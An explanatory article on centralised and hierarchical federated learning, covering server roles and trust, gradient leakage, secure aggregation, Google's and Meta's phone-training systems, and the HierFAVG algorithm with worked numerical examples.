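# Hierarchical and Centralised Federated Learning: Who Controls Training and Who Must Be Trusted

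## What a federated learning server does and what must be trusted

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients. The clients are phones in some systems and hospitals or banks in others. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server an update, which is either the changed model or only the change. The server combines the updates, sends out the improved model and repeats the cycle, often for thousands of rounds.

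McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, which hold photos and typed text too private or too bulky to copy into a data centre. They noted that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". In centralised federated learning, that is the root server, which deals with every client directly. In hierarchical federated learning, group servers each combine the updates of their own clients and pass one result up to the root server, so a client may have to trust two machines, and possibly two organisations.

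### One round of training

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round of centralised training into five steps:

1. The server picks clients from those that are eligible. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and produces an update.
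4. The server collects and combines the updates. It may drop the slowest clients once enough others have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

In a typical phone deployment at that time, each round used 50 to 5,000 devices, and training a model took 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

The usual way of combining updates is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. Client $k$ starts from the current model, makes one or more passes over its $n_k$ training examples, and returns its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The server then averages the versions, weighting each by its client's number of examples:

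$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients taking part and $n$ is the total of their examples.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. After local training they return the values 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The new global value is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.5, where a plain average would give 2.0. The weighting gives clients with more data more influence. It also lets a client gain influence by overstating how many examples it holds, because the server normally has only the client's own report of that number. If the smallest client declared 9,100 examples instead of 100, the global value would fall to 1.15.

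A common starting point also matters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values, the combined network performed badly. When both networks started from the same values, their average performed better than either one alone. The clients therefore need a shared starting model, which the server provides in federated learning.

### The server's separate jobs

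Averaging is a small part of what the server does. Before training, someone must define the task by specifying the model design, the training program, and settings such as the learning rate. Someone also chooses the clients and sets how many passes each makes over its data and how many rounds the run lasts. During training, the server aggregates the clients' updates and may filter out those that look corrupt. If the system uses encryption or certificates, someone manages the keys. Someone also decides who receives the finished model, and someone can stop a run. Avent and colleagues give the power to stop a run to the engineer who monitors it.

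Several of these jobs require judgement. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) complains that the server decides whose updates to accept, how to weight them and whether the model meets safety standards, while participants get no audit trail or recourse.

The averaging formula does not require one machine to do all eight jobs. *Hierarchical Federated Learning Architectures for the Metaverse* (Gu and Li, 2024) defines hierarchical federated learning by its intermediate aggregators, which sit between the data owners and the global server. Most papers call these aggregators "edge servers" and the global server "the cloud".

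```
Two layers                  Three layers

    root server                      root server
   /     |     \                    /           \
 c1     c2     c3           group server A   group server B
                               /    \              |
                             c1      c2            c3
```

*Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Vuknić, 2025) describes a three-layer round. The root server sends the model to the group servers, which pass it to their clients. The clients train, their group server averages the results, and the group repeats this for a set number of local rounds before its server reports to the root server.

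In this layout, group server A combines the first two clients from the example and gets (100 × 1.0 + 300 × 2.0) / 400 = 1.75. Group server B has only the third client and sends 3.0. The root server computes 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.5, the same result as before, without receiving the values 1.0 and 2.0. The results match only if the group servers report to the root after every averaging. In client-edge-cloud averaging (the HierFAVG algorithm), group server A can average several times before reporting, so its clients continue training from 1.75 rather than 2.5 and the final models differ.

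Each of the eight jobs can sit at either server layer:

| Job | At the root server | At a group server |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | One model and program for everyone | A regional model beside the global one |
| Choosing clients | Picks clients, or whole groups | Picks among its own clients |
| Setting the schedule | Number of global rounds | Number of local rounds between reports |
| Aggregating | Averages the groups' results | Averages its clients' updates |
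| Filtering bad updates | Checks what each group reports | Checks what each client sends |
| Managing keys | One set of keys for the whole system | Separate keys for each group |
| Releasing the model | Sends the global model to all | Passes it on, changes it or holds it back |
| Stopping a run | Ends training for everyone | Ends its own group's part |

Real designs mix the two columns. In *Group Formation and Sampling in Group-based Hierarchical Federated Learning*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, group servers sort their clients into groups, aggregate updates and check for tampering, while the root server picks which groups train in each round. On Raspberry Pi computers, the group-level encryption and tamper detection required at least as much work from a client as training did, and sometimes considerably more. *FoggyTrust* (2026) moves the filter down a layer, so that each group server scores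 its clients' updates against its own small reference dataset, on the assumption that clients within a group resemble one another more than clients across the whole system do.

### Three questions about trust

For any arrangement of these jobs, a client can ask:

- Who can see my update?
- Who can alter the model?
- Who can stop training?

One server may see participants' updates while another can change the global model. *Federated Forensics* (Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposed system in which police agencies train a model together. The group server, called the "regional hub", sees every agency's update and decides which ones to include and at what weight. The root server sees only regional totals, but it can change the global model that everybody receives. Even if the updates were encrypted, the group server would still know when each agency took part, and a long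 absence can point to a sensitive operation.

### Why an update can give data away

An update records how a client's data changed the model, and someone who sees it can sometimes recover the data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a text model with one input for each word in the dictionary. The update is a gradient, the list of adjustments that would reduce the model's error. The entries for words the user never typed are zero, so the nonzero entries show which words the user typed.

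Images can leak in a similar way. Suppose only one image in a batch activates a certain neuron in the network's first layer. The gradient for that neuron's weights is the image multiplied by some number $c$, and the gradient for its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) is $c$ itself. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the image exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, then subtract that image's share from the gradient, which often leaves another neuron with just one image, and repeat the process through the batch. This allowed a server that only observed an honestly trained network to recover 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard photo collection. The attack applies when the network's first layer connects every input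 to every neuron and clients send the gradient of a single batch.

Most modern image models begin with a different kind of layer, and the evidence for them is more reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested attacks in which the server guesses an image, computes the update that image would have caused, and adjusts the guess until it matches the real update. They judged reconstruction improbable against modern classifiers and object detectors in performance-optimised configurations, even from a batch of one image. One small detector became vulnerable when clients ran it in inference mode during training. They left out attacks that use exact formulas, partly because such attacks typically need a server that tampers with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive version needs no tampering,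 so these results do not rule it out. Whether updates are safe seems to depend on the network and on exactly what the client sends.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose sensitive information, and the pilot was not extended.

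### Adversaries and defences

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn from whatever it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) compares such a server to one compromised by an attacker who can store and study all incoming data but cannot install new code. A malicious party, called "Byzantine" in much of the literature, may also lie, alter results, omit messages or halt. Either kind of party may collude with others, pooling what they know to learn or change more than each could alone.

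Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of the updates but not the individual updates. In the common design, clients add random masks that cancel out in the sum. *SoK* (2026), a review of cryptographic training methods, explains that clients also hold shares of one another's masks in case a client drops out midway. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard, where the server would learn that at least one user in the group wrote a given word, but not which user.

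A malicious server can get around this by grouping one real client with fake ones and subtracting the fake clients' updates from the sum, which leaves the real client's update. In 2024, Daly and colleagues listed a robust defence at scale as an open problem.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, and systems meet it by adding random noise. Too much noise makes the result useless, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its guidelines that small groups may need more of it because they stand out. The amount of noise needed also depends on who adds it. According to *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025), a trusted group server that adds noise once on behalf of $m$ clients reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ compared with clients that each add their own. For a group of 100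 clients that is ten times less noise, but the clients must trust the group server to add it.

Both methods protect the clients' data. Poisoning threatens the model, because an attacker corrupts training data or updates to damage or steer it. NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from targeted and backdoor attacks, which change its answers only for a small set of inputs. In federated learning, an attacker can corrupt an update directly without altering the training data. Many filters discard updates that lie far from the rest, but this conflicts with secure aggregation because the filters require access to the individual updates that it hides.

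### Bottlenecks and single points of failure

Training can also stop without any attacker. A bottleneck is a component whose limited capacity slows the whole system. A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops it. Vuknić finds both faults in the single server used in centralised federated learning. They often appear together in the literature, but they need different fixes. Dividing 10,000 clients into 100 groups relieves the bottleneck because the root server receives 100 models per global round instead of 10,000, but global training still stops if that server crashes. A standby copy of the server would let training continue after a crash but would not relieve the bottleneck.

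Gu and Li report that some researchers drop the root server for this reason and let the group servers exchange models among themselves. Group servers can fail too. *Totoro+* (2026) points out that losing one cuts its clients off from the root server and interrupts their training. This does less damage than losing the root server, though perhaps not much less if that group holds data that no other group has.

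The *Trustless* paper also applies the phrase "single point of failure" to the server's power over whose updates count. This is a matter of control, since a server that never crashes can still weight updates unfairly.

### One owner, several owners, or no server

The three-layer diagram does not show who owns the machines. In Google's 2019 phone-training system, many aggregators had one owner, so dividing the work among them did not change which company a user had to trust. Research on group servers has also tended to assume that the layers cooperate. Withanage and colleagues observe that earlier designs treat the middle layer as a cooperative component that improves performance and forwards whatever it has aggregated.

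A group server whose owner is separate from the root server's can have reasons to withhold updates from the root server. In the police system that Withanage and colleagues propose, the group server sits at a legal border. It may use restricted material to improve its own region's model, but it keeps that material out of what it sends to the root server. They tested this in a simulation with four agencies in two regions, sorting malware into eight families, two of them restricted. A centralised system that obeyed the law by leaving the restricted data out of training recognised none of the restricted samples. The hierarchical system recognised 93.0 per cent of them at the agencies that held such data, 4.4 points less than a system that ignored the law, and no restricted update crossed the border. The hierarchical system relies on the agencies to label their data correctly, because the group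 server cannot detect a wrong label.

Separate owners may also distrust one another. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) notes that group servers often belong to different organisations and can fabricate the single value they report. In the three-client example, group server A could send 5.0 instead of 1.75. The global value would rise from 2.5 to 3.8, and the root server would have no client updates to check A's value against.

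Fully decentralised learning has no server. Clients swap models with a few neighbours and average what they receive until their models converge. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, find that this removes the threats that come from a server but creates new threats to privacy. For example, a client's neighbours receive its model directly, and Avent and colleagues note that secure aggregation does not fit easily into such a system. They also ask who chooses the model and the algorithm and who fixes problems, all of which a central authority may still do. For the police agencies, the absence of a server would itself be the obstacle, because there would be no point at which to enforce a legal restriction and nobody responsible for enforcing it.

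## Google's phone-training system: many aggregators under one owner

Google's system for training models on Android has the two layers of centralised federated learning, phones and a server, but the server is itself a hierarchy. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a cloud service built from four kinds of program, which Google can run on one machine or spread across data centres in several regions. At the time of the paper, the service had been in production for more than a year and covered about 10 million devices active each day, with up to 10,000 taking part at the same moment. A single round used only a few hundred devices, because adding more brought diminishing gains.

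### What each component decides

The system groups phones into populations, each containing all the phones that work on one learning problem, such as predicting the next word on Gboard, Google's keyboard. Engineers define tasks for a population, and each task is a specific training or evaluation job.

Every population has one Coordinator, which starts and synchronises the rounds and sets how many phones each Selector admits. The Selectors hold the connections to the phones and can run in data centres near them. Each Selector accepts phones at random up to its limit and gives the rejected ones a time to try again. These times bring phones in a small population together so that a round can fill up, and spread out those in a large population so that they do not all connect at once.

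For each task the Coordinator starts a Master Aggregator, which manages that task's rounds. The Master Aggregator starts enough Aggregators to handle the number of phones and the size of their updates. Each Aggregator combines the updates from its own share of the phones, and the Master Aggregator combines the results.

An Aggregator therefore does the work of a group server, while the Coordinator and the Master Aggregator split the root server's work. Google added the extra layer purely for capacity. An Aggregator has no region, no model of its own and no fixed set of clients, and the grouping does not change the result because each Aggregator reports after a single averaging.

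### One round from start to finish

Suppose a task needs 400 updates per round.

1. The Coordinator asks the Selectors for 520 phones. Google typically selected 130 per cent of the target, to allow for phones that drop out or run late. If too few phones turn up before a time limit, the system abandons the round.
2. The Master Aggregator starts, say, four Aggregators, and the Selectors forward 130 phones to each.
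3. Each phone receives the current model and a plan, which contains the training program, the rules for choosing examples from the phone's storage and the number of passes to make over them.
4. The phones train and report. On average between 6 and 10 per cent drop out, here 31 to 52 phones, because of errors, lost connections or an owner who picks the phone up. The Aggregators add up the updates as they arrive.
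5. Once 400 phones have reported, the server ignores the rest. The Master Aggregator combines the four results and the system stores the new model.

Meanwhile, the Selectors are already gathering phones for the next round. Training Gboard's next-word model, which has about 1.4 million parameters, took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each over five days and involved 1.5 million users. The model's first suggestion was right 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.0 per cent for the older model Google used as a baseline.

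Google deliberately selects more phones than it needs, so some of their work is discarded. In the logs of one population, 75 per cent of training sessions ended with an accepted update. Another 22 per cent finished training but reported after the server had stopped accepting updates, and 2 per cent broke off early. Slow phones are the most likely to miss the cut-off, so a setting Google chose for speed also affects whose data shapes the model. Bonawitz and colleagues list other sources of bias, including the requirement for unmetered wi-fi, which most people in some countries rarely have. They relied on live tests of the finished models to reveal any harm, and by 2019 they had seen none.

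### When a component fails

If an Aggregator or a Selector crashes, the system loses only the phones connected to it. The round can still succeed if enough phones remain to meet the task's minimum number of updates. In the example, losing one of the four Aggregators leaves at most 390 phones, so the round can succeed only if the task's settings accept fewer than 400 updates. If the phones were divided among many small Aggregators, losing one would have little effect.

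If the Master Aggregator crashes, the round fails and the Coordinator restarts it from the last stored model. For the keyboard model, that meant losing a few minutes of work. The failed round can't be recovered because every component keeps its data in memory, and the system writes to permanent storage only after the Master Aggregator has combined everything. Google accepted this loss because keeping data in memory is faster and leaves no logs of individual updates for an attacker inside the data centre to steal.

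Losing a Coordinator is potentially more serious, since nothing else can start a round for its population. The Selectors detect the loss and start a replacement. If several Selectors did this at about the same time, two Coordinators could run competing rounds from the same model. To prevent this, every Coordinator registers as the owner of its population in a shared locking service. The service allows only one owner, so the replacement happens exactly once.

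Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that the system continues to make progress "in all failure cases", but the cases they consider are failures of its four components. Every recovery also relies on the locking service, the storage that holds the last finished model, and at least one working Selector. They do not describe what happens if the locking service or the storage fails. Google presumably keeps several copies of both, but all populations still depend on them, as well as on the company's network and its willingness to keep running the system.

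Rounds can also fail when every machine is healthy. In 2024, Daly and colleagues at Google wrote that each point at which the system waits for enough phones is a potential failure point. A round can miss its threshold or run out of time in normal operation, so engineers have trouble telling harmless failures from real faults. They also found that a small change upstream could have a sudden, large effect downstream. Adding Aggregators does not prevent these failures, because the whole round must still reach its minimum number of phones.

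### Hiding updates with masks that cancel

In the basic system, an Aggregator holds each phone's update in memory. Google could switch on secure aggregation for a task to hide the individual updates. This works because the weighted average requires only the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the weights.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) worked out the protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. For example, suppose three phones hold the values 10, 20 and 30, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 125 becomes 25 and −13 becomes 87. Phones 1 and 2 agree on the mask 45, phones 1 and 3 on 70, and phones 2 and 3 on 12.

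| Phone | Calculation | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 45 + 70 = 125 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 − 45 + 12 = −13 | 87 |
| 3 | 30 − 70 − 12 = −52 | 48 |

The server adds 25, 87 and 48 to get 160, which wraps around to 60. That is the true sum of 10, 20 and 30, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Each message on its own looks like a random number.

This simple version breaks when a phone drops out. If phone 3 disappears before sending its 48, the server gets 25 + 87 = 112, or 12, instead of the correct 30, because the total still includes the two masks that phone 3 would have cancelled, 70 and 12. To allow for dropouts, each phone splits the secret key behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other phone. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, while fewer than $t$ give no information about it. The surviving phones send the server their shares of phone 3's key, and the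 server rebuilds the key, works out the leftover masks and subtracts them.

The repair can expose a phone's private value if the phone was slow rather than lost. If phone 3's 48 arrives after the server has rebuilt the phone's masks, the server can add 82 back, get 130, and read off the private value 30. A dishonest server could cause this deliberately by declaring a phone lost when it was not.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore gave each phone a second mask that it shares with nobody in advance. For a phone $u$ with value $x_u$, the message becomes

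$$y_u = x_u + \mathrm{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v>u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v<u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) \pmod R$$

Here $s_{u,v}$ is the secret seed that phones $u$ and $v$ both hold, $b_u$ is the seed of phone $u$'s own mask, and $R$ is the value at which the arithmetic wraps around. PRG is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a random-looking number for every parameter of the model. The phones also split $b_u$ into shares. At the end, the server may ask for shares of a phone's pairwise key if the phone dropped out, or of its own seed $b_u$ if it survived. An honest phone never gives out both kinds of share for the same phone, so one of the two masks always stays on each individual update.

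In Google's system the protocol takes four exchanges between the server and the phones, all within the reporting phase of one training round:

1. The phones send public keys, which the server passes on so that each pair can derive a common seed.
2. The phones send encrypted shares of their secrets to one another through the server. A phone that drops out during the first two exchanges is simply left out of the sum.
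3. The phones send their masked updates. Every update that arrives at this stage has to go into the sum, or the whole aggregation fails.
4. The surviving phones send the shares that the server needs to remove the remaining masks. Some phones can drop out here too, provided enough remain.

The value of $t$ determines how much collusion the protocol can withstand. If the server acts alone, $t$ must be more than half the number of phones. If up to a third of the phones may share what they know with the server, $t$ must be more than two thirds of the number of phones. The sum then still includes values from at least a third of all the phones, not counting those that collude.

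Protecting phones against a server that lies requires stronger precautions. Such a server could give phones conflicting accounts of which ones have dropped out, and so collect both kinds of share for the same phone. The 2017 design has an optional fifth exchange, in which the phones sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures. It also requires an independent registry of the phones' keys, because the server could otherwise invent all of a phone's partners. Google's 2019 system used four exchanges, and Bonawitz and colleagues claim protection only against honest-but-curious attackers who can read an Aggregator's memory. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, the short paper that preceded the full protocol, already accepted that a server relaying the keys could substitute its own. Its justification is that phones have no ready way to authenticate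 one another, and that the masks still stop anything short of an active attack.

### Why the masks stop at the group

Pairwise masking scales poorly because $n$ phones form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 phones have 4,950 pairs and 1,000 phones have 499,500. Most of the server's work comes from dropouts, because it has to regenerate the mask between each lost phone and each surviving one. If $d$ phones drop out, the server regenerates $d(n-d)$ masks, each as long as the model.

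In the 2017 tests, on a single processor thread and with 100,000 numbers per update, the server needed the following times:

| Phones | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

When 10 per cent of phones drop out, doubling the number of phones from 500 to 1,000 raises the number of masks to regenerate from 22,500 to 90,000. In tests, the time taken roughly tripled. The work also grows with the length of the update, and the Gboard model had 14 times as many parameters as the test updates. Google could use faster machines and more threads, but the growing work still limited one run of the protocol to hundreds of phones.

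The Aggregators offered a way around the limit because each one runs the protocol separately for its own phones. If 1,000 phones form ten groups of 100 and a tenth of each group drops out, each Aggregator regenerates 10 × 90 = 900 masks. Together, the ten Aggregators regenerate 9,000 masks, instead of the 90,000 required for a single group. The division also limits the effect of failures. No mask links phones in different groups, so a crashed Aggregator leaves no uncancelled masks in the others' sums.

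Grouping the phones makes each one less anonymous. The Master Aggregator adds the group sums without secure aggregation, so it handles each one in the clear. Each task has a parameter $k$, the minimum group size for aggregation. If $k$ is 100 and a rare word shows up in one group's sum, someone who reads that sum can narrow the source down to a group that may have only 100 phones, even if 1,000 took part in the round. A larger $k$ hides each phone better but requires more computation. Later protocols avoid this trade-off by using masks that span groups.

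A more efficient masking protocol, which Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues presented in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020), has also eased the limit. Each phone's computation and communication grow far more slowly than the number of phones. According to *DisAgg* (2026), each phone exchanges masks with a limited number of randomly chosen neighbours instead of with every other phone, which cuts the server's total communication from the order of $N^2$ to the order of $N \log N$ for $N$ phones. Daly and colleagues report that Google used this protocol to train Gboard and text-selection models with thousands of phones per round. The computing load that had forced the system into groups of a few hundred was therefore largely specific to the first protocol.

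### Who can see what

In the 2019 design, what each layer handles depends on whether the task uses secure aggregation:

| Layer | Without secure aggregation | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | Which phones are connected | The same |
| Coordinator | How many phones each Selector has | The same |
| Aggregator | Every update from its phones | Masked updates and their sum |
| Master Aggregator | The groups' sums | The groups' sums, each from at least $k$ phones |
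| Engineer | The combined model and summary statistics | The same |

The phones also sent Google operating logs with details such as the phone model, memory used and errors, but nothing that identified a person.

The separate programs in the table all belong to Google. Secure aggregation protects against an intruder or a curious employee who gains access to an Aggregator's memory. It offers much less protection against Google itself, which controls the Aggregators, relays the phones' keys and supplies the phone software that creates the masks. Daly and colleagues say that users of the early systems could choose whether to take part and could potentially inspect the programs on their phones, though it was difficult to confirm which code was running. Users could not check what the server did.

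An operator with that much control may be able to learn one person's contribution without breaking any mask. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) give the example of an operator who chooses whose data enters an analysis and runs it twice, once with the target person and once without. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves that person's contribution. A minimum group size does not prevent this, since both groups can be as large as the rules demand. Eichner and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2019 system, conclude that outsiders could verify it only through the published parts of its source code. Google's later enclave system is meant to close that gap.

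### Checks on plans and on phones

The power to define what the phones compute lies with Google's engineers, within limits that the company set. Before the server accepts a plan, the plan has to meet four conditions:

- The engineers built it from auditable code that colleagues have reviewed.
- It comes with tests, and it passes them in simulation.
- Its use of memory and other resources during testing stays within a safe range for the phones in question.
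- It passes on every version of the TensorFlow machine-learning software that it claims to support.

These checks guard against mistakes, such as a program that uses up a phone's memory, and the review makes it harder for one engineer to slip in a harmful plan. But the reviewers work for the same company as the engineers whose plans they review, and neither phone owners nor an outside body has to approve a plan. The engineer chooses where the system stores the combined model after each round, and the product team tests the finished model on live users before releasing it.

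Google wanted people to take part anonymously, so the server could not ask users to log in. Instead, it checked each phone using Android's attestation, in which the device provides signed proof of its hardware and software. This helps keep out fake phones and altered apps that might send poisoned updates. It does not protect against people who use many genuine phones to feed the model misleading data, a threat that Bonawitz and colleagues say they did not address.

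Each phone had to attest to the server that it was genuine, but the server gave the phone no such proof. A phone did not have to take part, and its software stopped training when the owner unplugged it or began to use it. Google controlled the choice of task, sample size, cut-off, group size and release. Dividing the server into many parts spread the computing load and limited the effect of most crashes to a few hundred phones or a few minutes of work, but Google still made all of these decisions.

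### Meta's version

Meta built a similar system, PAPAYA, which Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested on nearly 100 million Android phones. It uses the names Coordinator, Selector and Aggregator from Google's design but arranges the parts differently. A single Coordinator manages all tasks, and each task stays with one long-lived Aggregator unless that machine fails or becomes overloaded. There is no Master Aggregator, so each task's updates are combined in one place and the hierarchy is flatter than Google's.

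The larger change is an asynchronous mode, in which training does not wait for a round to fill. A phone joins whenever a place is free and reports when it is done. The Aggregator updates the model after every $K$ reports ($K$ was 100 in the main tests) and gives less weight to updates that started from an old version of the model. At the highest load, asynchronous training reached the same accuracy as synchronous training about five times faster and with about an eighth of the communication.

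Huba and colleagues also measured what happens when a server discards slow phones. They compared language models by perplexity, where a lower number means better predictions, after a million updates:

| Training method | All phones | Phones with the most data | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, waiting for every phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
| Synchronous, 30% extra phones and a cut-off | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 |
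| Asynchronous | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 |

The slowest phones were often those with the most examples, so the cut-off removed much of their data and the model worked less well for their owners. This problem did not appear in Google's 2019 live tests, which used different models and a different population. An average over all users might also hide a problem that mainly affects a few heavy users.

PAPAYA handles failures much as Google's system does. If the Coordinator is lost, phones that are already training carry on, but no new ones can join until the servers have elected a new Coordinator and it has rebuilt its records, which typically takes 30 seconds. If an Aggregator stops responding, the Coordinator moves its tasks to another Aggregator.

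PAPAYA hides updates using an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a server whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read. Each phone masks its update, sends the masked update to the Aggregator, and sends the mask's encrypted 16-byte seed to the enclave. Once enough phones have contributed, the enclave adds up the masks and releases only their total. The phones need no masks in common, so they do not have to be online together and the number of pairs no longer matters. However, users have to trust Intel's hardware to keep the enclave's memory private.

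Huba and colleagues describe how Meta could publish the enclave's code and let each phone check that the server's enclave is running it. Eichner and colleagues nevertheless classify PAPAYA as a system without external verifiability. This may be partly because the enclave handles only the masks. Meta controls the choice of tasks, the weights and the use of the finished model outside the enclave.

*Totoro+* groups Google's and Meta's systems with those of Apple, LinkedIn and IBM as single-master designs, each with one Coordinator. That is accurate for Meta's system, PAPAYA, but Google's had a Coordinator for every population, so losing one held up only one learning problem. *Totoro+* also objects that a Coordinator can balance work across a data centre only because one company owns the machines and can measure the load on all of them. When the machines between the phones and the cloud belong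 to several providers, no Coordinator can measure the load on them all.

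## Client-edge-cloud averaging: which training decisions move to group servers

In *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave each group server its own model, which Google's Aggregators don't have. Researchers commonly use the paper's algorithm, HierFAVG, as a baseline for later designs.

HierFAVG was designed to reduce delay. A phone can reach a nearby base station quickly, but each station serves few clients, and a model that learns from few clients is worse. A distant data centre can reach millions of clients, but over slow and unpredictable links. HierFAVG therefore averages models often at the base stations and occasionally at the data centre.

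### How HierFAVG runs

Two numbers set the timetable. Clients take $\kappa_1$ training steps between group averages, and each group server averages $\kappa_2$ times between root averages.

1. All clients start from the same model.
2. Each client takes $\kappa_1$ steps of gradient descent on its own data.
3. Each group server averages its clients' models, weighting each by its number of examples, and sends the result back to them.
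4. Clients and group servers repeat steps 2 and 3 until each group server has averaged $\kappa_2$ times.
5. The root server averages the groups' models, weighting each by the number of examples in the group. The result replaces the model on every client.

Let $v_i(k)$ be client $i$'s model just after its $k$-th training step, before any averaging:

$$v_i(k) = w_i(k-1) - \eta\,\nabla F_i\big(w_i(k-1)\big)$$

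Here $F_i$ is the loss (the model's average error on the client's data) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The model that the client carries into its next step is then

$$w_i(k) = \begin{cases} v_i(k) & \text{if } \kappa_1 \text{ does not divide } k \\[4pt] \sum_{j \in C_\ell} \frac{n_j}{n_\ell}\, v_j(k) & \text{if } \kappa_1 \text{ divides } k \text{ but } \kappa_1\kappa_2 \text{ does not} \\[4pt] \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{n_j}{n}\, v_j(k) & \text{if } \kappa_1\kappa_2 \text{ divides } k \end{cases}$$

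where $C_\ell$ is the client's group, and $n_j$, $n_\ell$ and $n$ count the examples held by one client, by the group and by all $N$ clients. If $\kappa_2 = 1$, this is ordinary federated averaging.

HierFAVG moves the averaging and a temporary model down to the group server, but almost none of the decisions. Liu and colleagues treat $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ as settings fixed before training, with the same values for every group. They do not assign the choice to either server, though it would naturally fall to whoever runs the root server, because all groups have to report together. Nobody selects clients, since every client takes part every time and belongs to exactly one group. The weights follow from the example counts, though the root server presumably has to rely on the group server for each group's total.

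### An example with four clients

Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0, and four clients hold equal amounts of data. Each client's optimum is the value that fits its data best. The optima are 0 and 2 in group A, and 10 and 12 in group B. Each time a client trains locally, its model moves halfway to its optimum.

| | Group A | Group B | Root server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
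| First group round | Clients reach 0 and 1; average 0.5 | Clients reach 5 and 6; average 5.5 | No contact |
| Second group round | Clients reach 0.25 and 1.25; average 0.75 | Clients reach 7.75 and 8.75; average 8.25 | Averages the groups to 4.5 |

A centralised system would average all four clients after each spell, reaching 3 and then 4.5. HierFAVG also reaches 4.5, but with one root exchange instead of two. If training continues, both systems approach 6, the average of the four optima.

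Without the root server, group A's model settles at 1 and group B's at 11. Each model suits its own clients but not the whole system. If the root server fails, the groups can therefore keep training, but they will train towards different models.

The outcome depends heavily on how the clients are grouped. If the clients with optima 0 and 12 form one group and those with 2 and 10 form the other, both group servers reach 3 after one round and 4.5 after two. Both then approach 6 even if they never contact the root server.

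The example favours HierFAVG in one respect, because every client moves the same fraction of the way to its optimum. Suppose instead that group B's clients in the original groups move three quarters of the way, because their losses have higher curvature, meaning they rise more steeply on either side of the optimum. If each spell is one gradient step on a quadratic loss, the value with the lowest average loss is now 7. A centralised system settles there, while HierFAVG with two group rounds per root exchange settles at about 6.56. In *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, Patel and Stich (2026) proved that limits on how much curvature differs between clients give an improved guarantee for federated averaging on convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and that this guarantee is nearly the best possible. Their proof covers only a single server, but differences in curvature also seem to explain why less frequent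 root contact worsens the result in the altered example and not in the halfway one.

### Differences between groups and within them

Liu and colleagues measured uneven data by comparing gradients. They write $\delta$ for the typical limit on how far a client's gradient can lie from its group's gradient, and $\Delta$ for the limit on how far a group's gradient can lie from the gradient over all the data. They then asked how far HierFAVG can stray, between one root average and the next, from ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. For convex losses the gap is at most

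$$h(\kappa_1\kappa_2, \Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\kappa_2^2 + \kappa_2 - 1\right)(\kappa_1 + 1)\, h(\kappa_1, \delta)$$

$$\text{with}\quad h(x, d) = \frac{d}{\beta}\Big((1 + \eta\beta)^x - 1\Big) - \eta d x$$

where $\beta$ limits how sharply the gradient can change. (Liu and colleagues print the last term of $h$ as $\eta\beta x$. This must be a slip, because the bound would then not be zero when all clients have the same data, as they correctly say it is.)

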